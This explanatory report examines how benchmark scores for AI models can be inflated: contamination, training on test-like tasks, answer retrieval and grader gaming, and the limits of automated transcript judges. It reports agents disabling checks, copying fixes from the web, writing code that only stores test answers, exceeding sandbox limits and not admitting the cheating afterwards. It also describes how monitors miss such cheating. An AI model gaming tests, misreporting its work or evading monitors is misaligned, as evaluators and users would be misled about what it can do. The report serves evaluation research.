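The two models also differ in more than what is usually called post-training. IT之家 reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to the others, with a design that needs less computation to process long texts. Such a change usually requires further training on ordinary text, which could have contained the tests. If the model did see the tests, it more likely saw them in post-training, but the shared base doesn't prove that.

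The release date of Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also weak evidence of whether a model had seen its tasks. That version revises an existing set of tasks, so a model could have seen many of them in an earlier version.

ARC Prize made a weaker inference from a model's reasoning in late 2025. Its puzzles are coloured grids, but language models receive them as numbers, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize's prompt for Gemini 3 mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model used the correct colours for the cells in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training data. But many ARC puzzles are public, along with code that contains the colour scheme. The model could have learned the scheme from this public material without seeing the puzzles that ARC Prize keeps back for official scores.

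### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified offers another way to look for contamination, because some of its hidden tests reject correct answers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they found.

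The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the instructions didn't specify. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had different faults.

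OpenAI also searched for contamination directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details of the original fix. All three models reproduced some of the original material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one fix from only the task's ID number.

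GPT-5 had the correct fixes, so its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the strongest cases and reviewed its published examples by hand. These examples are good evidence that each model was trained on some of the tasks, but they don't show how many, or how much this raised the models' scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but gives no figure for the effect.

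It ran the same search on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model reproduced a complete fix.

### How high can an honest score go?

The audit lets us estimate a ceiling for honest scores, like the one of about 70% for SWE-Bench Pro. About 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) were faulty, which is 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass a faulty task without inside knowledge, the best possible honest score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A higher score would need another explanation, such as contamination. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%.

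But the faulty tasks aren't strictly impossible. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible, and the audited set could include tasks that o3 had solved in some of its runs. A model might simply guess a required function name. If q is the share of faulty tasks that a model can pass honestly, the ceiling becomes:

highest honest score = (418 + 82q)/500

If q is 20%, the ceiling is about 87%, and if q is 50%, it is about 92%. An outsider who doesn't know q can't treat 84% as a firm limit. A model that solved every sound task would reach 85% by passing only 7 of the faulty ones.

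GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82 faulty tasks, q was at least 38% for that model, and a model that passed the same 31 could score about 90%. OpenAI treats these successes as a sign of contamination. If so, they don't count towards q for an uncontaminated model.

One of its examples is less clear-cut. A hidden test required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned that from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. The knowledge helped it pass a test it would otherwise probably have failed, but many human programmers who use Django would know it too.

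Contamination can also go unnoticed below the ceiling. Suppose a model passes 400 tasks, for a score of 80%. If 40 of these are faulty tasks that it passed from memory, it solved only 360 of the 418 sound ones. The total would not look suspicious. An outsider with the result for each task could check for contamination by counting passes on the faulty tasks and comparing them with those of models that had less opportunity to see the benchmark. Answer retrieval would leave the same pattern, so the outsider would still need the logs to tell the two apart.

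The 59.4% also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 had struggled with, and a faulty test is one reason a model struggles. The other 362 tasks probably contain fewer faults. Since o3 solved them consistently, any faults they do have can't lower the ceiling by much.

### Training that hides the evidence

Many statistical methods for detecting contamination look for unusual confidence. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it trained on, so this probability should separate the questions it has seen from those it hasn't. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this still works for reasoning models.

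The researchers deliberately contaminated models with questions from six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they took half of the questions, obtained worked answers from a stronger reasoning model, and fine-tuned a smaller model on these questions and answers together with clean data. They then tested how well ten detection methods could tell the seen half from the unseen half. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random seen question than to a random unseen one. Guessing would give 50%.

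Some detection methods worked fairly well at first. Several that needed no other model or data averaged about 73%, and one that assumed access to similar training data averaged 89%. Detection got worse after the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning, and kept getting worse as that training continued. The probabilities the model assigned to seen and unseen questions had moved closer together.

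The contaminated models kept more than half of their lead after reinforcement learning on clean data alone, so they hadn't simply forgotten the questions. Contamination had raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights by 8.8 points, from 38.4% to 47.2%. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated model still led its clean counterpart by 5.0 points. For a second model, the lead shrank from 7.4 points to 6.3.

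The researchers traced the effect to a feature of many reinforcement learning methods. These methods compare an answer's current probability with its probability when the model produced it, and limit the update if the two differ too much. A simpler method without this feature didn't hide the contamination, but adding the feature made detection harder. A developer could therefore hide contamination unintentionally by training a reasoning model in the usual way.

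Detection was even harder when contamination was the last stage of training. Wang and colleagues took models that could already reason well and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked answers. Scores rose greatly, but almost every detection method did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so confidence no longer distinguished seen questions from unseen ones.

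These experiments used small models and short training runs, so the effect may differ in the largest models. They also tested statistical methods for telling seen questions from unseen ones, and other traces may survive. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been through a lot of reinforcement learning and still stated hidden rules as it worked. In the experiments, showing a model benchmark questions without worked answers during reinforcement learning did not significantly change its scores. That may not hold for training on the scale Moonshot describes, where a model could be given the same hidden test many times and learn its rules from the rewards alone.

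The most useful result for an outsider may be that the score advantage outlasted much of the statistical evidence, so a detector that relies on probabilities can fail while the contaminated model still scores higher than it should on the benchmark. Newly written questions can expose that advantage, unless the training also improved the model on other questions of the same kind.

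## Was the model trained on tasks like those in the test?

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on tasks similar to those in the test, without showing it any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Researchers agree that contamination, or training on the test questions themselves, is against the rules, but no rule stops a developer from training a model on programming problems, and doing so benefits users who want programs.

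Training on the test task still distorts comparisons. If two models have the same scientific knowledge but only one was trained on multiple-choice questions, that one will score higher on a multiple-choice science test and appear to have more knowledge. If such training becomes more common each year, newer models will score higher than older ones even if nothing else has improved.

Developers can train a model on test-like tasks unintentionally. Some, including the makers of Qwen, added instruction data (requests paired with good answers) to pretraining. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The makers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared many data mixtures by their benchmark results, which may have favoured mixtures with more test-like material.

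### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 open base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters (weights), on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices around then. Moving the dividing date by a few months didn't change the findings.

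Models also differ in how much computation went into pretraining. The researchers estimated this as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and then fitted this equation, plus a term for random noise:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pretraining compute in FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations.
- c is the value of log C at which accuracy begins to rise above chance.
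- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an earlier one.
- θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.

The "max" keeps the compute term at zero for models too small to beat guessing. Suppose the logarithm is base 10, c is 22 and α is 20 points. An older model trained with 10²³ FLOPs should score 25 + 20, or 45%. If θ is 7 points, a newer model with the same compute should score 52%, and an older model would need about 2.2 times as much compute to match it.

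The estimated θ, the newer models' advantage, was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Both estimates were statistically significant, and the equation explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. But better data, better methods, contamination and training on the test task could all contribute to this advantage, and θ does not separate them.

### Giving every model the same practice

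If the newer models were ahead because they had trained more on tasks like those in the test, the gap should close once every model is given the same training on such tasks. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all 56 models before testing them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics examples.

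The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks. Scores still rose with pretraining compute, so the fine-tuning had not brought every model to the same level.

Next, the researchers tried to recreate the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same data. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the lead disappeared again.

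This shows that the remedy can cancel an advantage known to come from practice, but it doesn't prove that the newer models got their advantage that way. An older model trained on 600,000 mathematics examples might also catch up with a newer one that was ahead for another reason, such as better general training data.

### The questions or the format?

Changing a test's format gives more direct evidence. ARC Challenge, a school-level test unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format. The prompt gives the question without a list of options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

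In this format, the newer models had no significant advantage at equal compute. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers switched MMLU to the cloze format.

Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more than older models trained with the same compute. These experiments are weaker evidence about the 19-point gap on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution.

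Giving every model the same fine-tuning also changed the GSM8K ranking. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model was near chance. Afterwards, all three families scored about as well as expected for their compute. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in accuracy at a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

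### Abilities that appear earlier with practice

Training on similar tasks can also make an ability seem to emerge at a smaller scale. The older models scored near chance on MMLU until pretraining compute reached about 10²² FLOPs, and then improved quickly. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of pretraining compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% after.

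Earlier research traced some sudden rises in scores to the choice of metric, but the metric didn't fully explain the sharp rise on MMLU. The rise remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities a model gives to the answers, not just its top choice. The smaller models probably knew some of the answers but couldn't use that knowledge in a multiple-choice test. A new model that suddenly beats chance on such a test may therefore have learned the format, and a cloze version can help check this.

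### Which models can an outsider adjust?

The researchers report similar results for 36 instruction and chat models and on five more benchmarks, including GPQA. But the regression requires knowing each model's compute, which developers of closed models rarely disclose. An evaluator could still fine-tune two models without knowing their compute, but couldn't tell how much of the remaining difference came from scale. Most developers of closed models don't let evaluators fine-tune their models. Suitable fine-tuning data may also be unavailable, especially if a developer has paid for private training tasks.

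*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapts the remedy to cases without a set of training examples. The method trains each model on a single example from the benchmark, then applies reinforcement learning on the remaining questions before scoring the model on them. This made the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, much more similar. On a reasoning benchmark, the method was also more stable than ordinary fine-tuning. It still requires the evaluator to be able to train the model, so it mostly can't be used on closed models.

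For agents, a training project at Snowflake, a data company, offers a small comparison. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* describes reinforcement learning on software-repair tasks from public training sets. The company reports these scores for two small models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 9 billion:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, before and after | SWE-Bench Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|
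| 4 billion parameters | 47.4% → 65.0% | 25.0% → 38.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | 56.2% → 65.7% | 31.9% → 39.6% |

The larger model's lead fell from 8.8 points to 0.7 on Verified and from 6.9 to 1.3 on Pro. The larger model may already have been trained on more of this kind of work, or the training may have brought both models close to the limit of what it could achieve. Two models aren't enough to tell which. But the smaller model gained almost 18 points on Verified, which shows that training on this kind of work can raise scores that much without new pretraining.

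### What happens when familiar coding tasks change

If a model has only learned to do well on a particular benchmark, small changes to the tasks should lower its score. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests this on coding agents. It changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE and updates the solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames.

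A developer can overfit a model to DeepSWE by training it on similar tasks, and later training data can include the benchmark itself. Both are possible even though Epoch AI describes the benchmark's 113 tasks as written from scratch, with no solutions merged into the public projects they concern, and agents work on them without internet access.

Lo and Lo found that many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models in one scaffold:

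| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

They ran each original task four times and each altered task twice. Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent, so a cautious calculation counts each task only once. The drops are then about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors. Pairing each task with its altered version would probably strengthen the evidence.

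The two drops are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the altered tasks may be harder. An extra requirement adds a chance of error, and even a programmer who has never seen the original task can easily overlook an unusual one. The alterations could also have introduced faulty tests. Qin and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models may overfit to benchmarks, but their comparison doesn't control for difficulty.

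One control would be to run models trained before DeepSWE became public. DeepSWE already had results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 when VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* covered it in late May 2026. These models are unlikely to have been trained on the tasks unless their developers had early access.

GPT-5.4 scored 56% on DeepSWE. If the newer models' two drops happened only because the alterations made the tasks harder, GPT-5.4's score should fall by a similar amount on the log-odds scale, to between 34% and 40%. If it falls only a few points, added difficulty can't explain most of the drops in the newer models, and exposure to DeepSWE or training aimed at it becomes more likely. The estimate is rough because the 56% was measured with a different scaffold and on all 113 tasks.

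A better control for a new benchmark would be to write two versions of every task, publish one at random, and keep the other private. The two sets would then be equally hard on average, so a model that later did much better on the published set would probably have adapted to it.

SWE-Bench Pro comes fairly close to this design. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set and a held-out set, both from open-source projects, and a private set from startups' own code. The private set is a less useful control than the held-out set because the startups' projects may be harder or easier than the public ones.

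We also can't infer much about the difference between the two models from their drops. Kimi-K3.1-Pro led by 8.0 points on the original tasks and by 5.5 on the altered ones, a change well within the noise. Most of its lead seems to have carried over, even though both models did worse.

### Real capability or narrow fitting?

Researchers disagree about how much such gains are worth. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that coding scores can reflect pattern matching instead of capability. He therefore argues that no one should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers and a second score on cleaner tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on test-like tasks to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it proved effective. On this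 view, preparation is a problem only when some competitors have had more of it than others.

Both sides can be right about different models, because practice can improve a skill that is useful well beyond the test, or one that is useful almost nowhere else. A transfer test can help separate these cases. The evaluator runs the old and new models on the benchmark, on new tasks of the same kind, and on different tasks that need the same underlying skill. The following invented gains, in points, show three possible outcomes:

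| | Benchmark | New tasks of the same kind | Different tasks, same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad improvement | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Improvement on one kind of task | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Fitting to the benchmark itself | 20 | 3 | 0 |

Contamination can also produce the third pattern. Gains on different tests are easier to compare in log-odds than in points. The 4-billion-parameter model in Snowflake's project gained 17.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 13.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, but in log-odds its gain on Pro was 86% as large as its gain on Verified. The gain on Pro rules out fitting to Verified alone, but it doesn't show a broader improvement because both benchmarks involve software repair.

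*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) provides an extreme example of narrow training. It used reinforcement learning to train models with 107 million parameters on a few families of logic tasks. On tests from those families, the models were competitive with GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, which had only three examples in each prompt. Models this small would not come close to GPT-5.4 on most other work.

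Other experiments showed wider transfer. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained the same base model on the same data in two ways. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) sometimes made the model worse at general tasks.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared a model trained only on reasoning tasks with checkable answers to one trained on a mixture that also included general requests. They did about equally well on reasoning tests, but the first scored 13.3% lower on Arena-Hard, a test of more general requests. These results may not hold for every model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that conclusions about reinforcement learning depend on how well the base model already handles the task, and contrasts Qwen2.5, which is strong in mathematics,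 with Llama 3.1, which is weaker.

Private tasks can help show whether coding gains transfer, but a single score on them isn't enough. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of 65 tasks from the company's own code at least once in three attempts. In Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses ten tasks from other companies' private code, the best agent listed succeeded 38.8% of the time. The tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. To measure transfer, an evaluator would need to run an older and a newer model on the same tasks and compare their scores.

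Anthropic compared models in this way on 21 known software bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of them and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Anthropic also asked the models about the bugs without showing them the code, and there were nine that none of the models recognised. Sonnet 4.5 found none of these nine and Mythos 5.2 found five. If the two models were equally good, a 5 to 0 split would occur about 6% of the time. Remembering the bugs therefore probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, although Anthropic may have trained the newer model specifically to find bugs.

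Whether benchmark gains carry over to practical use also depends on who judges the work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of software projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. They would not have accepted many that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. If training mainly teaches a model to pass such tests, its score can rise faster than the share of its work that maintainers would accept.

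An outsider who can't run any models can still use published scores to look for gains that don't transfer. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. When two models' true scores differed by at least five points, its predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. As with predictions from a capability index, a score far above the prediction may point to targeted training. But some models are just unusually good at one thing, and the method would miss targeted training that covered all of the benchmarks.

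## Did the model look up the answers or game the scoring?

A gain that doesn't carry over to other tests can also come from what the model does during the test. An agent with tools may find an answer that was never in its training data, or get credit for work it hasn't done. Hamin and Edelman call these solution contamination and grader gaming in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI searched its old test logs for both.

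Answer retrieval, also called solution contamination, can affect even a benchmark newer than the model. In grader gaming, a model exploits the difference between a task and what its automatic grader measures. In one of CAISI's examples, a model had to fix a bug that made a check inside a program fail, and it disabled the check instead.

### Do better models do this more often?

Retrieving an answer takes skill, because the agent has to notice that someone has already solved the problem, find the solution and adapt it to the task. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a software bug from 2019, but the test machine's copy of the program already contained the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the fix. Users need agents that can reason and search like this, so developers train for these skills,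 and a better agent can usually exploit the same loophole more effectively.

A more capable model won't necessarily try to cheat more often, though. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its tests, in which agents had to break into simulated computer systems within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to exceed those limits, but more capable models didn't do so more often. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate was 14.1% of attempts for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI thinks the way developers train a model matters a great deal. It uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive.

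Success at cheating seems to depend more on ability. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, every model in CAISI's logs tried at least once to guess the secret string that counts as the answer, and all of them failed. Only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the more capable models, got credit by finding solutions online.

Two benchmarks designed to measure gaming give opposite results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tests to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5, the best coder in the study, passed 54% of one set. More capable models generally passed more, although newer Claude models passed fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

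*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's score on visible tests with its score on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap was larger for weaker models. But an honest agent that can build each feature and can't make them work together would also score lower on the hidden tests, so the gap partly reflects weak programming.

### Claude Opus 4.8 with and without the fixes

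Jain estimated that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro in a 2026 study for Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. An auditing model reviewed 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts at maximum effort without seeing which had passed. It classified 57% of the attempts as finding the fix on the public web and 9% as finding it in the project's later history, as in the Poolside case.

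Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. It removed the project history and blocked network access, except to registries that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The drop is much smaller than the audit alone would suggest. If 63% of the successes involved retrieval, those successes account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but sealing the environment removed only 14.1 points. The model could apparently still solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the fix. Counting every success that involved retrieval as a failure would have given a score of about 32%, far too low an estimate of what the model could do unaided.

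In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference on medical questions. Their agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one benchmark, but they estimate that leaks raised its scores by no more than 4% on any of the six benchmarks they studied. The agent would have answered many of those questions correctly without seeing the answers.

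### What this does to the trend

A loophole that raised every model's score equally would leave the trend unchanged, but Cursor found that newer Claude models gained much more than older ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in the sealed environment, while Opus 4.8's apparent lead over it shrank by about 13 or 14 points.

Jain gives fuller results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. These are the scores at maximum effort:

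| Model | Standard environment | Sealed environment | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |

Between the first and last of these models, the score rose by 14.8 points in the standard environment and by 6.0 in the sealed one. The newer model is still better, but extrapolating from the standard scores would predict progress more than twice as fast as extrapolating from the sealed scores.

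Retrieval can also make extra computation look more useful than it is. Raising Opus 4.8's effort from high to maximum added 8.1 points in the standard environment but only 2.8 in the sealed one. OpenAI's models don't fit the pattern. GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4 at the same effort levels, and neither lost more than 3.8 points.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Opus, and promotes its own benchmark based on private code. But Composer's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell even more than Opus's, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the study doesn't make Cursor's own model look good.

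A more serious concern is that the sealed environment may also have removed legitimate help, such as online documentation. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the most common use of the internet was to install software packages, which Cursor still allowed. Opus 4.6's score also barely fell, which suggests that these tasks require little else from the web. But Opus 4.8 may make better use of documentation, in which case 73.0% is too low.

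The score could also be too high because the model could have found answers in the package registries. CAISI saw o3 install the newest version of a library and read the fixed code there. A model may also remember a fix from training, which no network restriction can prevent.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

How METR treated cheating changed its June 2026 estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than a year of progress would have. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

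METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's estimated pace since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, models would need about 13 months to make that much progress.

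METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and each rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Cursor's results for Opus 4.8, a different model tested on a different benchmark, show how wrong that assumption can be. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that the model could have solved all of those tasks honestly, and it puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

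Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated is a neutral compromise only if it cheated on a fairly typical selection of tasks. In this case, leaving them out gave METR no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a horizon of this length, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

All three figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have changed the estimate even if the model's weights were the same.

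An outsider could read these results as a standstill or a huge leap. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge the model's likely ability, but an outsider checking whether progress has departed from the trend can't use the trend as evidence.

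METR also had more access than most outsiders, including to the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

### What a sealed rerun can miss

Rerunning the benchmark in a sealed environment is the most direct way to measure how much retrieval raised a score. To explain a jump, an evaluator has to run both the old and the new model in the sealed and open environments, as in the earlier crossover design. The evaluator should then check the logs for tasks that a model solves only in the open environment. If the model copied a fix, the points it lost in the sealed environment came from retrieval. If it only read documentation, the sealed environment probably took away legitimate help. Some results will change between runs by chance,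 so the evaluator should repeat the runs.

Even without network access, a model can exploit a weak grader by passing its tests without doing the work. Extra hidden tests can catch some of this, as in SpecBench, where one agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

Evaluators also don't always know whether their environments match. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading the others' published logs. It now runs coding tests fully offline.

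### How reliable are automated audits?

A transcript audit examines the log of what an agent did, so it can reveal how the agent got its answer. The logs are often too long for people to read in full, so evaluators use other models as judges. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models review each log. They receive the score, the intended solution and examples of what to flag, and CAISI combines their confidence ratings.

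Automated judges miss some problems and flag some clean logs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) compared them with human graders. For improper access to answers, a judge based on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases that people had identified and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean logs. One based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%.

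Suppose that 100 of 1,000 logs contain retrieval. The GPT-5.4 judge would flag 70 of them and 144 clean logs, for a total of 214, more than twice the true number. The Sonnet judge would flag 42 of them and 45 clean logs. Its total of 87 is close to 100 only because the 45 clean logs it flags nearly offset the 58 retrieval logs it misses. More than half of its flags would be wrong.

If an evaluator knows the share of real cases that a judge catches (s) and the share of clean logs that it wrongly flags (f), it can correct the total:

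true share = (flagged share − f)/(s − f)

For the GPT-5.4 judge, this gives (0.214 − 0.16)/(0.70 − 0.16), or 10%, as it should. But the error rates have to be measured on logs similar to the ones being judged. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with known weaknesses, the judges flagged almost every log, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. Applying the Sonnet judge's error rates to Cursor's 63% gives 157%, which is impossible. Cursor's auditor must therefore have had different error rates, which Jain doesn't report.

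A stricter definition also gives lower figures. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a case only if the log shows that an answer or other shortcut was available, that it affected the result, and that the grader gave credit for it. On 53 human-labelled science logs, the paper's judge detected 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions.

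On SWE-Bench Pro, they selected 130 logs that looked suspicious and confirmed only 14 (10.8%). Most of the logs in their study came from Opus 4.8, and Cursor's auditor found retrieval in 63% of that model's successes. The two studies applied different standards of proof and may have given the agent different web access. Neither percentage measures how the model behaves in general.

Sources differ even in how they treat failed attempts. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) instructs its judge that a failed search for an answer doesn't by itself count as gaming, whereas AISI's rates include failed attempts.

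A judge can't detect cheating that isn't in the log. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), an automated judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which another benchmark's auditors had found cheating. It missed the other one because the script involved wasn't in the log. Complex work is also harder to judge. Zhong and colleagues found that, on ImpossibleBench's altered tests, monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42 to 65% in larger software projects.

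Outsiders can still audit published logs, such as those for Laguna S 2.1, to rule out widespread retrieval. Mohl and colleagues suggest checking about 120 logs with an automated judge, because if 5% of the logs contained retrieval and the judge caught half of those cases, the chance of catching none would be 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. Someone has to check the flags by hand, because a judge like the GPT-5.4 one would wrongly flag about 19 of 120 clean logs.

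### Telling the model not to cheat

The easiest check is to add an explicit rule, but models don't follow such rules consistently. On short programming problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop if a test was faulty and report the problem. On larger software tasks, a similar instruction reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. It found that a rule reduced the overall rate of gaming from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but a Kimi model's rate hardly changed.

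If a model's score drops when the prompt forbids shortcuts, shortcuts probably contributed to the original score. If the score stays the same, the model may never have used shortcuts or may have kept using them despite the rule, and evaluators can tell which only by reading the logs. A rule can also forbid legitimate methods. CAISI found that its old instructions for CVE-Bench had ruled out reading the target program's source code, which human researchers often do.

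Asking the model afterwards is less useful. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating attempts, and described the attempts as wrong less than half the time.

Instructions can also make a model look up answers more often. Jain found more attempts to do this when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A developer could add that instruction only to make its agent more persistent, and the score might rise because the agent looked up more answers.

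## Has a model changed behind an unchanged name?

Rerunning a hosted model can explain a score jump only if the model's name still refers to the same weights and settings. A company can change either without changing the name, and outsiders have tried to detect such changes since at least 2023.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

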